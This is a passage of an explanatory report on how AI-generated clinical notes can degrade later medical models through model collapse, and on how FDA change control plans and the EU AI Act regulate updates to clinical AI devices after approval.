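The intensive care models changed patients' outcomes, which then skewed the next model. Software that drafts notes can affect later models more directly, because its own words go into the record. If a developer trains a new model on those records, the model learns partly from the older software's writing and reproduces its omissions. Researchers call the resulting decline "model collapse". He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated it with medical text and images in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. In their main test, the later models were trained without any human writing, a much harsher condition than any measured in a hospital.

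### Five generations of models

The researchers trained a first model, generation 0, on real records and had it write an equal number of artificial ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original general-purpose model, generation 1, only on the artificial records. They trained generation 2 on generation 1's output, and continued this way up to generation 4. Because every generation started from a fresh copy, catastrophic forgetting could not explain a decline.

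| Real data at the start | Model |
|---|---|
| 216,307 chest X-ray reports from Boston | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) |
| 790 clinical notes from several specialties | GPT-2 |
| 9,464 sets of discharge instructions | GPT-2 medium (355 million) |
| 1,000 records of glaucoma patients in Beijing | Qwen3-8B (8 billion) |
| 9,781 chest X-rays with their reports | R2GenGPT, built on Llama 2 (7 billion) |
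| 5,534 chest X-rays | An image generator |

GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards.

### Shrinking and growing vocabularies

The vocabulary of the radiology reports fell from 12,078 different words to about 200 by generation 4. The paper reports a 98.9% drop, but its own figures give 98.3%. In the sample the researchers checked, no generation 4 report mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture.

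In the clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 222. The researchers also measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. If q is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln q)

A perplexity of 20 means a model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. On real clinical notes, perplexity rose from 17 to 787. Yet in a separate test on radiology reports, the last generation scored 1.08 on its own output, meaning it predicted that text almost perfectly. A developer who tested such a model only on text like its training data would think it was excellent.

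In the eye clinic notes, by contrast, the vocabulary more than tripled, from 11,195 words to 37,456, but much of the growth was irrelevant words. Terms that distinguish one type of glaucoma from another became 78.5% less frequent. A reviewer who tracked only the number of different words would have reported an improvement, so it would be safer to count the terms that affect treatment in that clinic.

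In the discharge instructions, practical phrases about taking medicines, follow-up visits and warning signs fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words, while stock phrases became more common.

### X-ray reports that missed disease

R2GenGPT was given the same real X-rays in every generation, and only the reports it learned from were artificial. Its output still collapsed. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% at first to 0.9% by generation 4, or fewer than 100 different reports for 9,781 X-rays.

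The rate of false reassurance, where a report says "no acute findings" about an X-ray with a critical abnormality, tripled from 13.3% to 40.3%. These percentages appear to be shares of all reports. The rate was probably far higher among patients who had a critical abnormality, since average sensitivity for five such findings fell from 80% to 8%.

Some of the paper's other figures conflict. It gives the share of X-rays that the first model classified as normal as 60% in one place and 40.1% in another. It gives the fall in an overall safety score as both 55% and 70%, and the raw scores, 0.843 and 0.381, support 55%. It also reports that generation 4 classified 95% of all X-rays as normal and labeled 95% of all X-rays as showing a pneumothorax (collapsed lung).

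The software that scored the reports may have caused this result. It looked for negations only in the 30 characters before each term. In a standard sentence like "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion, or pneumothorax", the "No" comes 45 characters before the last term, so the software could miss it and count a pneumothorax as present. The overall decline is clear, but the rates for individual findings are unreliable.

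### Artificial X-rays of middle-aged men

The image generator's X-rays became steadily less realistic, and the patients they seemed to show became more alike. The share who appeared to be male rose from 53% to 70%, and ages clustered around 60. Pneumonia and consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, appeared less often.

He and colleagues also trained diagnostic models on 5,000 artificial X-rays and tested them on real ones. These models had an AUROC 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for fractures than models trained on 5,000 real X-rays. The generator worked at 128 × 128 pixels, much coarser than a clinical X-ray, so it would have lost some fine detail in any case.

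### What two physicians rewrote

Two physicians edited 100 AI-written discharge summaries, four for each of 25 patients, until they considered each one acceptable. They did not know which model generation had written which summary.

| Model that wrote the summary | Text changed | AI text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real summaries | 57% | 59% |
| After one round of artificial data | 65% | 48% |
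| After two or three rounds | 88% | Under 22% |

The physicians had to change more than half of the text even when the model was trained only on real summaries. The simulation therefore started with a model much weaker at writing than the products hospitals buy.

When He and colleagues asked physicians to correct bad summaries, the physicians noticed how bad they were. The experiment did not test how much a doctor would catch at the end of a full clinic, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that human review fails in practice because fluent text gets past busy doctors.

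### Real data, more data and filtering

The researchers tried three remedies using GPT-2 and 5,000 radiology reports. The first mixed real reports into each generation's training data, and the second generated more artificial reports. The third filtered the mixture, keeping the artificial reports most similar to real ones and the most unusual real reports, because unusual reports are more likely to describe rare conditions.

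| Training data | Different words in generation 4 | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|---|
| All artificial, 5,000 reports | 62 | 211.5 |
| All artificial, rising to 25,000 | 84 | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 43 | 8.2 |
| 25% real, filtered | 93 | 8.1 |

Mixing in real reports best preserved the models' ability to predict real text. Perplexity rose from about 5.4 in the first model to 6.8 after four generations with 50% real reports, and to 6.2 with 75%. But models trained with 25% real reports used even fewer distinct words than those trained with none. Filtering doubled the vocabulary, but only to 93 words, which is too few for a radiologist to work with.

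Generating more artificial reports did not solve the problem. The paper says it made the problem worse, but the perplexity of 211.5 had a standard deviation of 209, so the difference could be due to chance.

The results for images were similar. Filtering a mixture with 25% real X-rays improved image quality by 40%. Using 75% real X-rays reduced the distortion in patients' ages by about a quarter, which the paper mistakenly calls an increase.

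### How rare findings disappear

Part of the loss came from how the models selected words. A language model assigns every possible next word a probability, p. A setting called temperature, τ, changes these probabilities by raising each p to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. When τ is below 1, likely words become even more likely.

He and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for the radiology reports. Suppose a model has two options at some point in a report, "fracture" with a probability of 10% and "no fracture" with 90%. At this temperature, it would write "fracture" only 4% of the time. If each later model learned the previous model's rate exactly and used the same temperature, the share would drop to 1% and then to 0.2%. Another setting discarded the least likely options once the others added up to 95%. The temperature would already have raised "no fracture" to 96%,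 so "fracture" would vanish in the first round.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) warns that such settings remove rare cases from the next training set. The GPT-2 radiology reports were especially vulnerable because they didn't describe real patients; the model received the word "Findings:" and generated the rest. A program that drafts visit notes starts from a real conversation, so it should mention a fracture that the patient and doctor discussed, even if fractures are rare.

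### Adding artificial data without deleting the real data

Hospitals keep their old records when they install a text generator, so AI-written notes add to the existing data rather than replace it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested both replacing the training data with artificial data in each generation and adding artificial data to everything collected before. Small language models got steadily worse at predicting children's stories when the data was replaced, but did as well as before or better when the new data was added to the old.

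They also proved a result for simple linear models. If the first model's error is E, the error after n generations is:

data replaced: n × E

data added: at most about (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E

After ten generations, the error is 10E if the data are replaced and about 1.55E if they accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65E. Each generation's mistakes matter less because they make up a shrinking share of the accumulated data.

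In a test with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data, including the original real images, still generated both men and women but stopped producing details such as glasses. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature. They consider a general breakdown unlikely under realistic conditions but expect some loss of rare cases, at an unknown rate. Losing rare cases is the more worrying problem for medicine, because a model can do well on average and still miss unusual diseases.

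*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports a more pessimistic result, that some harm generally persists unless the artificial share of the data shrinks towards zero. Its experiments kept the total amount of data fixed, so each artificial example replaced a real one, as in He and colleagues' mixing test. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies a case closer to a hospital's, in which new real data keep arriving, and finds that giving the real data enough weight can prevent collapse.

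As in the Toronto simulation, training only on recent records would lose the protection that the older ones give.

### How much AI text enters records

Vanderbilt offered an AI scribe, a program that drafts notes from conversations, to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025. By the end of March, 20.1% of visit notes included its text, according to Vanderbilt University's *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026). *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that 8.4% of notes (26,583 of 315,242) in a network of emergency departments were AI-generated between May 2024 and June 2025. Across five US academic centres, 21% of 8,581 clinicians had adopted a scribe, according to HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026). The share of notes written with AI has probably grown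 since, but these figures are far below the 100% in the main simulation.

Doctors also edit the drafts, but the amount varies widely. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. In the typical note, the physician changed 9% of the words, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of notes unedited. Physicians who reviewed 356 drafts found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of them, such as a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it.

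If doctors were equally likely to edit notes with and without serious errors, about 0.8% of notes (0.149 × 0.053), or 60 of the 7,545 in the pilot, would have entered the record unedited with a serious error. The study did not measure the true number, which is probably lower because doctors are more likely to edit a note when they see a mistake in it.

Editing was heavier in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), which compared 62,811 draft note sections with the final versions. Clinicians deleted an average of 3.4 sentences per section and inserted 2.6. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors deleted only 5% of the AI's words but added many of their own. The software wrote roughly three-quarters of the final text, though the published totals do not quite agree. If the share was the same at Vanderbilt, AI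 would have written about 15% of the text in new visit notes. That is less than the 25% in the mixture with the least AI text that He and colleagues tested.

*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that doctors edit the assessment and plan section most. This is reassuring because that section contains the diagnosis, and omitting a rare disease there would do the most harm.

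Notes corrected by doctors can still be poor training data. A doctor may add a test result that nobody mentioned during the visit. A model trained to produce the corrected note from the conversation alone would learn to make up test results. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) estimate from 30,000 real visits that more than 45% of edited notes contain at least one change that the software's inputs did not support. In a test with simulated edits to hospital summaries, training on all the edits made models invent more details, and removing the unsupported edits first largely prevented this.

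### Marking which text came from AI

Developers can filter out AI text, or give human text more weight, only if the record shows which is which. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that at Stanford, the scribe fills four sections of an ordinary note template, and a separate statement records that the patient was told about the scribe and that a clinician reviewed the text. Such a statement can show that AI helped write a note, but not which sentences it wrote.

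The tool, Microsoft's DAX Copilot, was trained on more than 10 million encounters, according to its product page, which *The new narrative medicine* cites. This shows how clinical encounters become training data, but not that AI wrote any of the notes from those encounters.

If AI-written notes aren't marked, they are hard to identify later. In *The detectability paradox*, experts distinguished AI-written medical reports from human ones with only 60% accuracy, while a computer classifier managed 98%. When most notes are human, even 98% accuracy produces many false flags. If 84 of every 1,000 notes came from AI, as in the emergency network, and the classifier was equally accurate on both kinds, it would correctly flag 82 of them but also flag 18 that people wrote. Notes that mix AI and human writing would be even harder to classify.

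He et al. want hospitals to tag AI text permanently and to require a minimum share of human-written records in training data. Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, proposes an automatic digital signature on every AI-assisted entry and separate archives of records written without AI. Shih accepts that the clinical harm is still speculative and that nobody has observed it at scale. But tagging seems worthwhile even if the risk turns out to be small, because a text's origin is easy to record when the software writes it and may be impossible to recover years later.

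Archives of notes written without AI are harder to justify as the only source of training data. A model trained on an archive that ended in 2024 would be subject to ordinary drift. If the hospital kept adding notes from doctors who do not use an AI scribe, the archive would stay current but overrepresent those doctors' specialties and patients.

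## US and European rules for models that change after approval

A company needs a regulator's permission to sell clinical AI as a medical device, and the law governing that permission suits products that stay the same. The Congressional Research Service explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use. To change the device significantly, its maker generally has to apply again.

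That works well enough for a hip implant, but a company that retrained its model every six months, like the researchers in Perth, could need two new applications a year. If it avoided them by not retraining, the model would drift. To address this, the US and the EU both let makers get planned changes approved in advance.

### From a 2019 proposal to the current guidance

In a discussion paper in April 2019, the FDA proposed that a maker describe its planned changes in its original application and explain how it would make and test them. If the FDA agreed, the maker could carry them out without applying again. Congress wrote this arrangement, called the predetermined change control plan, into law in December 2022.

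The FDA then published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the two differ little, except that the final version covers all AI, not only machine learning. The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The details below come from the 2024 version, but the current one, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts for a plan.

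The guidance is not binding, so makers can propose another approach, but they must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it. If a company departs from its plan, the FDA can generally treat the device as illegal to sell, and can go to court to stop sales.

### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms.

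The plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, so "improve the model" would be too vague. In this example, the change is a significant drop in false alarms, with sensitivity falling no more than an agreed margin below the original device's. The maker must also state how often it expects to update the software, whether updates will be manual or automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

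The modification protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker has to keep the test data away from the people developing the model, and should generally collect it from different hospitals than the training data. The maker sets the passing criteria in advance and compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one. If a version fails because of a problem with the plan itself, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The protocol also explains how the maker will tell users about a change and monitor the device afterwards.

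In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the other changes. For example, retraining the alarm software might make it slightly less sensitive in elderly patients, and a later change to accept a new sensor might affect the same patients again.

| Change | Can a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new data of the same kind to improve accuracy | Yes |
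| Accepting images from another make of scanner | Yes |
| Adding the patient's age as an input | Sometimes |
| Claiming better results in one group of the original patients | Sometimes |
| Extending the device to a new condition or kind of patient | Generally not |
| Changing the device's intended use | No |

A maker can cross these limits by accident. In another version of the FDA's example, the retrained alarm software turns out to predict instability. The maker needs a new application before offering the device for prediction, because the plan covered only detection and included no method for testing predictions.

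The FDA will consider plans for continuous learning, in which software installs its own updates, and suggests that makers limit how much these updates can change the software. There is no clear public evidence that the FDA has authorised a continuously learning device.

Most AI devices reach the market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, the law requires the new device to be equivalent to the version that the FDA reviewed, not to a later version that the maker changed under the plan.

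### An update to a lung-scan reader

Fibresolve reads CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If that information is missing, the software uses version 1.

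Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues ran both versions on the same 300 patients (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, 2026). Some of them work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF whom it identified | 34 of 83 (41%) | 37 of 83 (45%) |
| Patients without IPF whom it ruled out | 188 of 217 (87%) | 191 of 217 (88%) |

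The test required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. Version 2 passed easily, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. That is encouraging, but ten patients are too few to establish an improvement.

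A margin of 10 points is wide for a device that finds 41% of cases, but the plan also required version 2 to meet the minimums set for version 1, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%.

The choice of patients is a bigger limitation. They came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018, so the test can show that the new version is no worse on those patients, but not that it works well with current scanners and treatments. IMVARIA had also validated version 1 on the same patients. None of them were in the training data, but a company that tests successive versions on the same 300 people will gradually learn which changes happen to improve results for that group. The FDA asks makers that reuse test data to explain how they will prevent this.

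### How a series of passed tests can add up to a decline

Drug researchers have long known that if each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last, the tenth may be far worse than the first. They call this bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examined whether the same thing could happen to software under the FDA's 2019 proposal.

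Under one rule, an update is acceptable if it improves at least one measure and worsens no other by more than a set margin. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and a model starts with sensitivity and specificity both at 80%. If updates alternate between lowering sensitivity and lowering specificity, each time by 2.5 points, while raising the other by 1.25, both measures fall by 1.25 points every two updates.

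| Updates | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 8 | 75% | 75% |
| 16 | 70% | 70% |

Each of the 16 updates is acceptable compared with the version just before it. But the last version misses 300 of 1,000 patients with the disease, up from 200 with the first.

Feng and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of proposals that followed this pattern. When each proposal was tested only against the latest approved version, about nine updates were approved on average. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. A company could cause such a decline unintentionally, for instance by making a model cheaper to run or fitting it too closely to its training data.

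Harmful updates can also pass a test by chance. If the test wrongly passes 5% of harmful updates and a company submits 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Software makers can submit updates much more often than drug companies can submit drugs.

Comparing every update with the original model largely prevented the decline in the first simulation, but it did badly in another, where the proposed updates first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better. The original model had a sensitivity of 70%, so almost any later update was good enough to pass. The final model had a sensitivity of 75%, compared with 80% when each update had to pass a comparison with the latest version.

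The FDA's advice to compare a new version with both the original and the most recent one is better than either comparison alone, but it can miss a gradual decline. If a model improves from 70% to 80%, later versions can lose a point or two at a time until they are back at 70%, without any version being much worse than the one before it or worse than the original.

Feng and colleagues close this gap by comparing each update with every version ever approved. They also cap the expected number of bad approvals, which they set at 0.2 over a window of 15 rounds in their simulations. A test with a 2% chance of passing a bad update adds 0.02 to that number, so ten such tests reach the cap, and the company has to wait until old tests drop out of the window. A less strict variant raises the cap each time a new version proves better than an earlier benchmark. Neither method approved any bad updates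 in the two simulations above.

The drawback is delay. In a third simulation, the developer retrained a model on a growing dataset, so most updates were real improvements.

| Policy | Average sensitivity over the whole period | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every update | 92% | 96% |
| Error budget | 83% | 95% |
| Never update | 57% | 57% |

The strict policy eventually produced almost the same model, but patients had a less accurate one in the meantime. Updating slowly was still far better than not updating at all.

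These results assume that the patient population stays the same, which is rarely true when drift is the reason for updating. When the researchers let the ranking of the versions change over time, the strict policy averaged 69%, slightly worse than the 71% from never updating, because harmful updates looked good at certain moments. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies approval rules for changing patient populations. Feng and colleagues also doubt that any automatic policy can control errors forever without blocking too many good updates. They suggest that experts review the model thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic rules for the updates in between.

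### Few devices have a plan

Only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports this count by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who call the low number a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

An earlier paper, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 17%, which is hard to reconcile with their count. If both counts were right, only 15 plans would remain for 2023 and 2025 together, which seems too few for a period that includes the first year after the final guidance. The two teams probably selected devices or defined plans differently. By either count, most makers of AI devices do not have a plan.

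Hospitals may also find it hard to learn what a plan allows. About a quarter of the 43 plans had no public description of how the maker would notify users. Of the plans that had one, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, and only 30% on writing to users directly. If an update changes the number of alerts and no one at the hospital has reread the label, staff could mistake the change for drift.

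### The EU AI Act and the UK

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" AI beyond those in ordinary device law. Clinical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and must be assessed by an independent body before sale. This category includes most commercial software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

Article 15 of the Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Their developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

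The clause clearly fits the Toronto simulation, in which the loop began with wrong predictions. It fits the Mount Sinai simulation less well, because there correct warnings made the next model worse. It also seems to miss the case where one company trains a model on notes written by another company's software, because it concerns the future operation of the system that produced the output.

Other articles cover records and monitoring:

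- The system must log events automatically, and the maker and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- The hospital must follow the maker's instructions, put trained people in charge of oversight and monitor how the system works. If it suspects a risk to patients, it must tell the maker and suspend use.
- The maker must collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use.

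Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. The amiodarone reminder in Boston was faulty for more than three years, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could not have worked out when the fault began.

The Act has its own version of the change plan. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning, a change does not count as substantial if the maker planned it before the first assessment and described it in the technical documents. It is less clear how this applies to a model that its maker retrains once a year and locks between updates.

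Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties would apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. In December it proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the Act, so that most of these duties, including the clause on feedback loops, would no longer apply to them directly. A company or hospital that needs to know its current duties should check the latest consolidated text rather than a summary of the 2024 version.

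Since June 2025, makers of medical devices in Great Britain have had to collect safety and performance data under a written plan and report serious incidents faster. The UK's regulator agreed principles for change plans with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2023, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US were all moving more of their oversight from approval to real-world use in 2026. This shift brings conditional authorisation and new monitoring duties for companies. Harvey thinks these changes could help patients only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring.

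### Models that hospitals build themselves

Developers submit a change plan as part of an application to sell a device. A hospital that builds a model for its own wards and never applies submits no change plan, and no regulator checks its updates.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA now at the American Enterprise Institute, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that these models should be regulated, but differently from commercial devices. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* support the plan.

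There is a good case for a middle course between requiring a full application for every model a hospital builds and leaving hospitals unsupervised. Requiring full applications would probably stop many hospitals from building any models, and a hospital that knows its own patients and data can often correct a fault faster than a distant company. But Owens and colleagues found poor maintenance even at large academic centres, which suggests that hospitals need some oversight.

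The proposal leaves out non-academic hospitals that adapt a model to their own patients. Hospitals that fit Epic's sepsis model to local records, for example, are partly its developers. Rules based on what a hospital does to a model would cover more of these cases than rules based on the type of hospital. The laboratory rules described earlier work this way.

EU device law has an exemption for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself. The hospital cannot supply the device to another organisation, has to run a quality system, and must justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. It also has to review its experience with the device and correct faults. No independent body assesses these devices, so they may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, to which the clause on feedback loops applies. That would be odd, because a hospital that retrains its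 model on its own records is especially exposed to such loops.

### Faster updates and weak checks after approval

Supporters of change plans argue that slow approval can harm patients. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* says methods that assume a system stays the same are inadequate for AI, and that change plans let makers refine a model with real-world data. In *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a surgeons' society similarly warns that without well-designed plans, regulation could delay improvements.

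The breast-screening AI in Aberdeen needed a new threshold after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. A plan can cover new versions of imaging equipment, so a maker with a suitable plan could have tested and released the new threshold without another application. The maker would still have needed to notice the problem and find enough confirmed cancers to set the threshold, and these steps may take longer than the paperwork.

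A plan also allows a company to update its model but does not require it to, and the FDA does not treat it as a violation if the company never makes the planned changes. A company could therefore have an authorised plan for correcting drift and still leave a drifting model on the market, at least until the problem became serious enough to break other device rules.

Critics who think the checks after approval are too weak have good evidence that makers seldom measure whether their devices help patients. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices cleared by December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial and found only three that anyone had evaluated for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. They may have missed some studies, but probably too few to change the conclusion.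 A test showing that an update is no worse than the original device cannot show that the update helps patients if nobody knows whether the original did.

Accuracy tests before release also cannot detect harm that appears only in use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a harmful cancer model that became more accurate after launch. A later version of that model could pass every comparison in its plan.

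These are arguments for stronger monitoring rather than for abandoning plans. A device without a plan faces the same weak checks after approval, and its maker has more reason to put off a needed correction. The best arrangement would probably allow quick updates but hold them to a fixed minimum standard and compare them with both the best and the most recent earlier versions. It would also include a regular outside review of patients' outcomes.

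People disagree about whether the FDA has the legal power to require this. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the legal changes it needs to oversee AI devices. Congress has since ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor these devices in use. According to the Congressional Research Service, others think its existing powers are enough. ECRI's monitoring contract may supply some of the missing data, but it gives the FDA no new authority over makers.

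The FDA's most relevant unfinished guidance is its draft on managing AI devices throughout their life, published in January 2025. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the draft discusses plans for monitoring devices in use, detecting data drift and responding to safety problems. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on 1 October 2026 the FDA listed the final version among its top priorities for the next 12 months. The agency took comments on those priorities until 30 November. Device makers will not have to follow the guidance even after it is final.
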